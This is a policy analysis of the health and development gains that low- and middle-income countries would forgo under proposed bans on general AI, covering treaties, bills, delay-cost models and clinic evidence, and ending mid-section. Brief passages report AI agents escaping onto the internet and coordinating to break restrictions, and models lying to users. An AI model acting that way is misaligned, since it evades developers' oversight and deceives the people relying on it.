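# Development and Health Gains Poorer Nations Would Forgo Under a Ban on General AI

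## General AI, narrow AI and the proposed bans

In recent years, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several bans on developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond some level of ability. The mildest would forbid only superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Stricter ones would halt the training of general-purpose systems more capable than today's, but would still allow software that does a single job, such as reading chest X-rays or forecasting rain. Supporters of these bans fear that a sufficiently capable system would escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction.

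Supporters of a halt acknowledge that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risk of AI takeover. The paper lists several drawbacks of the treaty, including that it "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", ends the American lead in AI and imposes a cost on financial markets. It does not estimate the value of the forgone capabilities. Scher and colleagues think the treaty is worth these losses because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable.

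Critics of a halt argue that much of the loss would fall on people in low- and middle-income countries, who have little say in the decision. These countries, called "poor countries" here for short, are those below the World Bank's high-income line. Many of them lack doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, so a capable program on a cheap phone could be worth more to a family there than to one in Toronto or Seoul. But the help might never have reached that family, or a narrower program might have served it nearly as well. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much of the useful AI is general and on which ban is adopted.

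### What counts as general AI

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. A tuberculosis clinic in Nigeria, for instance, can run its chest X-rays through a program that scores how likely each patient is to have the disease. The program can do nothing else, so if the clinic wants help with malaria slides, it needs another program, which somebody must build from a different collection of images.

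A general AI system can do many kinds of cognitive task. Today's examples are the large language models behind chatbots. A nurse can ask such a model about a drug dose, have it translate the answer into Hausa and then use it to draft the monthly report to the health ministry, though nobody built it specifically for any of these jobs. The term also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Scher and colleagues define as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. Beyond AGI, it covers superintelligent systems, which, if anyone built them, would outdo the best malaria researchers at designing a vaccine and the best officials in Uganda's health ministry at planning how to distribute it.

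The line between narrow and general AI is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Developers train foundation models on broad data so that others can adapt them to many uses. One example is Llama, a family of language models that Meta lets people download, which a programmer in Nairobi can run on rented or local machines. Programmers usually adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, fine-tuned Llama on Swahili text to help answer the questions that pregnant women and new mothers send by text message.

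So the Kenyan service has a narrow purpose but is built on a general model. The same combination is found in what the World Bank calls small AI, low-cost tools for basic phones and weak connections. Anyone drafting an exemption for narrow AI has to decide whether a fine-tuned general model qualifies. The decision matters more in poor countries, because few organisations there could afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

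### A treaty to halt training

Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for a halt, a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The treaty would limit AI by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

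The upper limit is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can download. By the figures that Scher and colleagues use, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Training a model equal to either with 2025 methods would take four to five times the limit.

With only a compute limit, however, the treaty would delay better general AI but not prevent it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. If an ability takes *C* operations today, it takes *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years. Three to the power 2.1 is about ten, so an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would fall within the 10²⁴ limit in roughly two years, and one that takes 10²⁶ in a little over four. Progress can also come in jumps.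 By the same estimate, the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

For that reason Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research that would make general models more capable or would undermine verification. These restrictions do more than the compute limit to make the treaty a true halt. They matter particularly to poor countries because much of the research that fits an ability into fewer operations also makes AI cheaper, and a clinic with almost no budget needs cheap AI. Scher and colleagues want the rules to be as narrow as possible and promise explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. It is less clear whether the carve-outs would cover a drug-design model that needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or a medical assistant built on a general language model.

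The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster at the legal limit would therefore be too small for secret work on frontier models but large enough for a university department. A ministry that wanted a national data centre would have to admit inspectors, who would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

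People could keep using existing models, and much of the verification work consists of distinguishing this use from training. A hospital in Dhaka that relied on a 2025 model could keep it and give it new treatment guidelines with each question. But the hospital could not expect a much better model until the halt ended, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to take development further. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might also be too short. Any estimate of the lost benefits would depend heavily on whether the halt lasted five years or thirty.

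### The bills in Washington and London

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced systems, after which developers would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The article, an Associated Press report, also describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

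The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill text that followed three weeks later sets a higher bar. The technology reporter Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions add a second test, which a system meets if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

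The difference between "match" and "beat" matters because current language models match people on many written tasks, and a court could well find that those tasks make up a broad range. Under the September summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence. Together, the two provisions could have removed current models from use, even though a ban on superintelligence appears to leave them alone. The later wording makes that outcome less likely.

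The bill's pause would cover systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train, as Stan reports, which is ten times the treaty's limit. An American company could therefore still train models the size of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which the treaty would prohibit. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the threshold Stan reports applies regardless of a model's purpose, so a model for designing vaccines would have to wait if its training took 10²⁵ operations, just as a chatbot would.

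The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition has a deadline, and a hostile president or a slow Senate could keep the department understaffed for years. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

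Another provision could cover systems far less capable than superintelligence. Casar drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Scher and colleagues note that existing models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Read literally, the provision might therefore outlaw general models now in use. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions more mildly, as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Regulators who read the clause that way would leave most current models on the market.

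Even some people who favour regulation object to the ban's permanence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to set up an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the proposal because it is permanent and unilateral.

Britain's counterpart is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought it to Parliament in September 2026. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligence, so even running such a system would break the ban. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports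 that the bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting the precursors to superintelligence and commit Britain to lead talks on an international agreement. As in the American bill, the ban's scope depends heavily on the meaning of "precursor", since a narrow reading would leave ordinary language models untouched while a broad one would stop their successors.

More than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers have left room for narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills such as Sobel's seldom become law.

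A national law also binds only the developers within its reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A clinic in Kampala can use a Chinese model as easily as an American one if it works in the right languages. On these figures, the clinic would lose some months of progress under the Sanders–Casar pause if other countries did not follow, compared with decades under a treaty that held worldwide.

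### Two calls for a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). It sets no compute threshold and does not call for a pause on less capable systems. Its preamble acknowledges that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. An earlier open letter, quoted in the same draft bill, went further and called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023.

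Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the Statement. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes alternatives to superintelligence. He argues that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy in one system, and that AI lacking at least one of the three remains a tool under human direction. For example, a protein-folding program is highly intelligent in its field but not general, while a chatbot is general but acts only when asked. In his view, such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines. He would enforce the distinction partly by capping training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

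Tool AI in this sense is a broader category than narrow AI because it includes general assistants that do not act on their own. If Aguirre is right about what tools can do, poor countries would lose little under such a cap. The argument is weakest where skilled people are scarce. Somebody has to direct a tool and check its work, and a district hospital without a radiologist may have nobody who can.

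### Ceiling bans, freezes and withdrawal

For estimating losses, the proposals fall into three kinds. A ceiling ban forbids only superintelligence and lets other general AI keep improving. A freeze stops the training of more capable general models but leaves existing ones in use. A withdrawal also takes existing general models out of use, so that only narrow AI remains. Under a ceiling ban, the Kenyan text-message service could move to a better model every year. Under a freeze, it would keep its current model. Under a withdrawal, it would lose that model and rely on its human staff and whatever simpler software they could find.

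| Proposal | What it would forbid | Existing general models | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research toward more capable general AI | Stay in use | Freeze |
| Sanders–Casar bill, during the pause | Work on systems at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, in the United States | Stay in use, unless they count as superintelligence or a precursor | Freeze |
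| Sanders–Casar bill, after the pause | Superintelligence, permanently | Sellers of advanced AI need a charter | Ceiling ban |
| UK bill | Superintelligence, with restrictions on precursors | Depend on the meaning of "precursor" | Ceiling ban |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Stay in use | Ceiling ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | AGI and superintelligence | Stay in use below the cap | Ceiling ban with a lower ceiling |

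None of these texts aims to withdraw general AI. Anyone who estimates the losses from a ban by assuming that language models would disappear from clinics and schools is therefore estimating the effects of something the ban's advocates have not asked for.

Withdrawal could still happen gradually, either through the precursor clauses or through delay, because a halt that begins later is likely to affect more of the AI already in use. Scher and colleagues explain that their treaty can restrict training alone only as long as no existing model is too dangerous to run. Once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary operation, or that could largely automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well. They wrote that about the models of 2025. By September 2026, Sanders and Casar were already treating current systems as dangerous. *Sanders, Casar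 to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents reached the internet on their own that July and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. It also lists supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems among the new agency's duties.

### Access for poor countries

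Only the treaty offers poor countries anything specific, as an inducement to join. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could attract members with benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They do not specify a quantity or price, or single out countries by income. States that stayed outside would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions. Most poor countries would also have little influence over the thresholds. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and later members would likely be states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

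The sponsors of the American bill mention other countries chiefly as places where somebody might build superintelligence. Their summary and press release call for international agreements and export controls to prevent that. Neither document contains a provision on poorer countries' access to permitted AI, nor does the Statement on Superintelligence.

Another of Sanders's Senate bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes safeguards. According to Legisletter's online summary, it would also prohibit exports of chips, servers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable rules. The prohibition would apply whatever the data centre was for, so if Malawi had no such rules, it could not import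 American hardware for an AI data centre even to run tuberculosis software.

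## Setting up the calculation

The forgone gain from a ban is the benefit that poor countries would have had without it, minus the benefit they have with it. Nobody can observe both, so an estimate has to build the difference from parts. For each domain, such as clinics or farming, and for each year, the calculation is:

forgone gain = *B* × *u* × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the net benefit, compared with today, if general AI kept developing and everyone who could benefit from it used it. *u* is uptake, the share of those people or institutions that would use it. *r* is the retained share, the fraction of the gain that people would still get under the ban, from permitted AI or other means. Summing the losses over years and domains gives the total, as long as every domain is measured in the same unit.

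In an invented case, a general AI assistant would avert 10,000 deaths a year if every clinic in a country used it well. Only 30% of clinics would use it, and under the ban, narrow programs and extra nurses would recover 40% of the gain. The forgone gain is 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1,800 deaths a year. Because the three factors multiply, modest optimism about each one compounds, and doubling all three would overstate the loss eightfold.

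The retained share compares results, not technical ability. Suppose a narrow program is half as good as the general assistant but twice as many clinics use it, perhaps because it runs without an internet connection. Then *r* is 1 and the country loses nothing. The kind of ban matters mainly because it affects *r*, which will usually be higher if existing general models stay in use.

In the formula, benefit is also proportional to uptake, which is only roughly true. The first clinics to adopt a tool are often city hospitals that already have good doctors, so the first 30% of clinics may deliver much less than 30% of the possible benefit.

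### Units

One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A child's death from malaria at two adds far more DALYs than a man's death from a stroke at 80, and a cataract operation can avert DALYs without saving a life. Deaths averted are the easiest unit to understand, but they give those two deaths equal weight and leave out blindness, chronic pain and other illness that does not kill.

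Researchers report the effects of education trials in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations lifts a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The unit depends on who sat the test, so the same number of newly learned words counts as a larger effect in a class with similar scores than in a mixed one. To measure growth, economists use income per person, usually adjusted for local prices.

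An estimate should report these units separately. Deaths and DALYs overlap, because DALYs already include the years lost to early death. Learning and income also overlap, since pupils who learn more tend to earn more as adults. Even where two gains don't overlap, adding them requires an exchange rate, such as a dollar value for a year of life, and that choice can easily affect the total more than everything else in the estimate.

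### Delayed gains and permanent losses

A ban can postpone a gain or prevent it, and the total forgone differs greatly between the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that general AI would help researchers develop a medicine that averts 50,000 deaths a year in poor countries at full use. It would arrive at the start of 2035 without the ban and at the start of 2045 with it. In both cases uptake rises evenly from 0 to 80% over eight years and then stays there, so the medicine eventually averts 40,000 deaths a year.

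| Years | Deaths averted without the ban | Deaths averted with the ban | Forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035–2042 | 160,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| 2043–2044 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 2045–2049 | 200,000 | 62,500 | 137,500 |
| 2050–2052 | 120,000 | 97,500 | 22,500 |
| From 2053 | 40,000 a year | 40,000 a year | 0 |

The loss comes to 400,000 deaths, or ten years at 40,000 a year. In the formula, *r* is 0 until 2045 and then climbs to 1 by 2053. The shape of the uptake curve doesn't affect the total, because the ban moves the whole curve ten years later without changing its shape. Poor countries lose ten years at the final level of use, whether the climb to that level takes two years or twenty. The total does depend heavily on the final level, and would fall to 100,000 deaths if uptake stopped at 20%.

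If the medicine never arrived, the loss would reach 440,000 deaths by the start of 2050 and 840,000 by the start of 2060, and it would keep growing by 40,000 a year.

A delay can also become a nearly permanent loss. Suppose a vaccine wiped out the disease at the start of 2048. Without the ban, the medicine would have averted 360,000 deaths by then. With the ban, it would avert only 22,500, because most of its useful life would have passed before it arrived.

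### Length of the ban, horizon and discounting

Scher and colleagues recommend that world leaders weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause. In the example, each year of delay results in 40,000 deaths. A five-year ban might delay a medicine by more or less than five years. The delay would be shorter if chemists found the medicine without general AI, and it could outlast the ban if companies had closed their research programmes and had to restart them.

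The horizon is the last year that the estimate covers. If the count in the example stops at the start of 2050, the loss is 377,500 deaths, a little below the full figure. But if a medicine were due in 2048 without the ban and in 2058 with it, an estimate with the same cut-off would include only 10,000 deaths and miss the other 390,000.

A short horizon can exaggerate a loss too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that puts all its computing power into safety research first, then follows its original development schedule with a delay. In one version, the company also gives safety research all the computing power that development does not need. Its customers lose all the value of its services when the loss is measured over two years, but only 13% when it is measured over five. Most of the value comes in the later years because the company's computing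 power doubles every six months and its models improve.

Discounting gives less weight to later benefits. At 3% a year, discounted to the start of 2035, the loss of 400,000 lives falls to about 308,000. The permanent loss, which has no limit without discounting, becomes about 1.2 million lives. The usual reason for discounting money is that people can invest it and have more later. Nobody can do that with a life saved in 2035, so an estimate should at least show deaths and DALYs undiscounted.

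### The value of a life year in different countries

Combining health and income in one total requires putting a dollar value on a year of life. The economist Charles Jones does this for the United States in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), valuing a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000 a person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he calculates that a valuation of this size would make avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

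The dollar value assigned to a year of life falls steeply for poorer people. In Jones's equations it depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. For someone who consumes $8,000 a year, a fifth of the American average, the equations give about $35,000 for a year of life when γ is 1 and $3,200 when γ is 2. Jones does not apply them this way, and the lower figure is implausible because it makes a year of life worth less than half a year's consumption. But any method that scales the value of life with income tends to assign less value to poorer people's lives. A dollar total could therefore show a net gain from saving one American while letting several Malawians die.

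Counting a life year equally everywhere avoids this, and keeping the health results in deaths or DALYs does so automatically. Income gains need more weight when they go to poorer people, because an extra $100 does more for a poor family than for a rich one. When γ is 1, that $100 is worth five times as much to someone who consumes a fifth as much.

### Common errors

The estimate should count only people who would benefit from the technology, not everyone exposed to it. If 200 million people own phones that could run a health chatbot, all of them are exposed, but far fewer will ask it about a fever. Fewer still will get better advice than they would have had from a nurse and be able to act on it, and only these people count as benefiting.

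Adding gains in farming to gains in GDP counts the farming gains twice, because GDP already includes farm output. GDP also includes the extra output of healthier workers, but it mostly excludes the value to them of being alive and well. An estimator can add up gains by sector or start from GDP, but should not add the two totals together.

Many estimates also wrongly compare general AI with no progress at all. Child deaths fell for decades without general AI, thanks to vaccines, bed nets, cleaner water and rising incomes, and a ban would stop none of these. Jones instead assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without advanced AI.

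Finally, *B* is a net benefit, so it has to count the ordinary harms that a ban would avert as losses. A general model that helps a nurse in Lagos can also recommend a wrong dose, help scammers write convincing messages in Yoruba and displace call-centre workers. The risk of catastrophe needs a separate estimate. Gan sensibly reports lost services and catastrophe risk as separate results, without converting one into the other.

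### Existing arguments about the cost of delay

The simplest argument multiplies yearly deaths worldwide by the length of the delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for faster development because it would benefit billions of people now alive. He writes that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that faster medical progress might have prevented. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

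Barnett's figure looks too high even on generous assumptions. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), which makes some 620 million in ten years, and growth in the number of old people would not raise that to a billion. More importantly, Barnett treats nearly every death as one that AI would prevent from the first day of the decade. In the formula, this means uptake is 100% and the retained share is zero. Neither is realistic for poor countries, where many people die of malaria, tuberculosis and diarrhoea although cheap treatments exist.

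Some people argue that narrow tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, could keep improving while general AI waited. Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for health than general AI agents that could do many kinds of work, because medical progress also depends on manufacturing, distribution and delivery. He points out that more research spending in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. If Barnett is right, narrow AI would deliver only a small part of the gain. But his argument also implies that uptake would be low wherever hospitals lack staff, electricity or drugs, unless general AI could fix those problems too.

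Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about superintelligence, offers a more careful model that considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

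These limits assume that everyone gets the new medicine. Suppose instead that only a share *u* of people in poor countries get it, while the rest still have a life expectancy of 40 years. With the 20-year gain, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 60*u* + 40(1 − *u*). At an uptake of 20% that is 44 years, and the limit falls from 33% to 9%. With the 1,400-year assumption it falls only to 87%, because the gain is so large that even a small chance of it can outweigh a high risk. Bostrom's case for speed is therefore far more sensitive to access if superintelligence brings ordinary medical progress than if it ends ageing.

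Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting exposes people to ordinary death, at a rate of one in 40 a year, but lowers the risk of disaster at launch. The best launch date is when another year of waiting would lose as many expected life years as it saved. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, or 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate, according to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

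Unlike many writers on the subject, Bostrom discusses the poor. He argues that people who are poor, sick or old should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but does not close it. If society gives extra weight to those who are worse off, the best launch date moves earlier still.

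But the conclusion follows only if the benefits reach the poor in time. In Bostrom's model, everyone's death rate falls at launch, though he accepts that medicines from systems just short of AGI would need long trials and then more time to spread around the world. He also expects any dramatic change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, for example from new bioweapons or war. He leaves aside which countries would benefit most.

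Jones's model gives income a larger role. He asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, it would be 29%. Infinite consumption without any health gain would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer. Longer life does not lose its value in this way, and Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

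Jones, however, starts with an average American. He notes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards, since extra consumption is worth more to them. His results may therefore understate how much growth matters in Niger or Nepal. They may also overstate how much of that growth would reach those countries, because consumption per person grows at the same rate for everybody in his model. The model can't represent a country that falls behind because its exports lost their market to automation.

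In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it leaves out future generations and replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He argues that most people would refuse even a small chance of universal death in exchange for a thousand years of life. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. More than four-fifths of that population lives in low- and middle-income countries, so his condition would give them a decisive say. In the online discussion of his own paper, Bostrom replied that he endorses its perspective only as one part of a more plausible view.

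### Whether delay counts as harm

Opponents of a ban sometimes describe the forgone gain as the number of people the ban would kill. Supporters answer that failing to speed up a cure is not the same as causing a death. They argue that a factory owner who poisons a well kills the people who drink from it, but a foundation that refuses to fund a malaria vaccine does not kill the children who later die of malaria. On this view, the disease kills the children, and nobody had a right to research that had not yet been done.

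The foundation only declines to help, though, while a government that bans general AI stops other people from helping. Such a government is more like a border guard who turns back a lorry full of medicine. Most people would hold the guard at least partly responsible for the deaths that followed, even though disease was the immediate cause.

The comparison is imperfect because the medicine in the lorry exists and patients are waiting for it, while a ban on training new models stops work whose results nobody can predict. The government's reason also matters. People would judge the guard differently if there were good grounds to think the lorry also carried a bomb, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether there are such grounds.

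How well the comparison fits also depends on the type of ban. If a government withdrew a general model that a clinic in Malawi already used to check prescriptions, patients who suffered as a result could reasonably say that the government had harmed them. Under a freeze, the clinic would keep the model but miss future improvements. The claim of harm would then be weaker, even if the freeze led to more deaths in the long run. The distinction affects who is responsible and how strong a justification the government needs. It does not change *B*, *u* or *r*, or the years of life a woman loses if she dies in 2040 for lack of a medicine.

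## Estimating gains in clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Much of the region's primary care therefore falls to people with less training. In Kenya these are often clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and may have no senior colleague to ask. In rural Nigeria the main provider may be a community health extension worker, trained mainly in outreach and basic care.

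AI could supply some of the missing judgement by reading an image when no specialist is available or by checking a health worker's plan. Agweyu and colleagues report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poor countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of those patients needed better decisions, which AI can help with directly, but many also needed drugs, oxygen or surgery that the clinic didn't have and that AI can't directly supply.

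### Narrow AI: tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is usually curable once diagnosed. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *Global Tuberculosis Report 2025* that 10.7 million people fell ill with the disease in 2024, but health services recorded only 8.3 million new cases. Sputum tests that detect the bacterium's DNA are accurate but too expensive to give to everyone with a cough. A chest X-ray can identify the people most worth testing if someone is available to read it.

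The reading programs are neural networks trained on thousands of X-rays from people with and without the disease. The clinic sends everyone whose X-ray scores above a chosen level for a sputum test. *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin and colleagues, 2021) tested five such programs on nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. All five did better than local radiologists. The best, when set to catch 90% of the people with tuberculosis, correctly cleared about 74% of those without it. If ten people in 1,000 had the disease, that program would send 266 for a sputum test, including nine of the ten with tuberculosis. The clinic would miss one patient but do 734 fewer sputum tests than if it tested everyone.

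In 2021 the WHO approved the use of computer programs in place of human readers to screen X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, and tuberculosis services in dozens of countries now have them. There is less evidence about their effect on treatment. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough in Malawi* (MacPherson et al., 2021) reports a trial that randomised about 1,460 patients at a clinic in Blantyre. Of those who had both computer-read X-rays and HIV tests, 3.0% started tuberculosis treatment within eight weeks, compared with 1.1% under usual care. Their median wait for treatment was one day, compared with 11 under usual care. The trial was far too small to detect a difference in deaths.

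About half of people with untreated tuberculosis die of it, and treatment succeeds in nearly nine cases out of ten. If X-ray programs brought treatment to a tenth of the 2.4 million people missing from the 2024 records, they would avert about 106,000 deaths (240,000 × 0.5 × 0.88). This rough estimate is generous, because some of the missing patients get unreported private treatment and others would be diagnosed later. The whole gain would come from narrow AI, so poorer nations would not lose it under a ban on general AI.

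### Narrow AI: eyes and pregnancy

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before the patient notices, and timely laser treatment can prevent blindness. In AI screening programmes, a nurse photographs the back of each eye and software grades the damage. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) tested Google's software on 7,651 patients in Thai primary care. The software caught 91% of the cases that threatened sight and retina specialists caught 85%, with similar rates of false alarms. Google said in 2024 that the software had supported about 600,000 screenings.

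Photographs taken in ordinary clinics are often worse than the ones in the training data. In Thai clinics, the same program rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade (Beede and colleagues, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Patients also have to act on the result. In Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues gave some patients an AI result immediately, while others waited several days for a human grader (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake*, 2022). About 52% of the first group went to their eye appointment, compared with 40% of the second. The faster result helped, but nearly half of the patients who received it still didn't go. The health gain from this kind of screening is preserved eyesight, so an estimate should count it in DALYs.

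An ordinary pregnancy ultrasound requires a sonographer who can find and measure the fetus's head. With AI guidance, a midwife can instead move a hand-held probe across the woman's belly in a fixed pattern, and the program estimates the stage of pregnancy from the video. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps* (Stringer et al., 2024) reports a test of this method on 400 women in Zambia and the United States. Novices using the program were off by 3.2 days on average, and trained sonographers using standard machines were off by 3.0 days.

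Knowing how far along a pregnancy is can save a baby's life, because steroid injections help babies who are about to be born very early but may harm others. *Antenatal Dexamethasone for Early Preterm Birth in Low-Resource Countries* (2020) reports a WHO trial that dated pregnancies by ultrasound, in which the injections cut newborn deaths from 23.5% to 19.6%. But nobody has yet shown that AI-guided scans reduce deaths, and scans without AI did not reduce them in an older trial. In that trial, *Routine antenatal ultrasound in low- and middle-income countries* (2018), Goldenberg and colleagues trained health workers in five countries to scan pregnant women. Deaths among mothers and babies did not fall, and women with complications were no more likely to give birth in a hospital. AI could make scans much cheaper without changing the care women receive afterward.

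### Existing general models: the Penda Health studies

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees to its electronic records, with reminders for a few common conditions. These changes and other quality-improvement work raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the reminders could not cover the variety of patients who came in, so Penda later built an assistant called AI Consult on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI.

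AI Consult runs in the background of a visit, and the clinical officer makes every decision. Whenever the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model checks the record so far and shows a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on.

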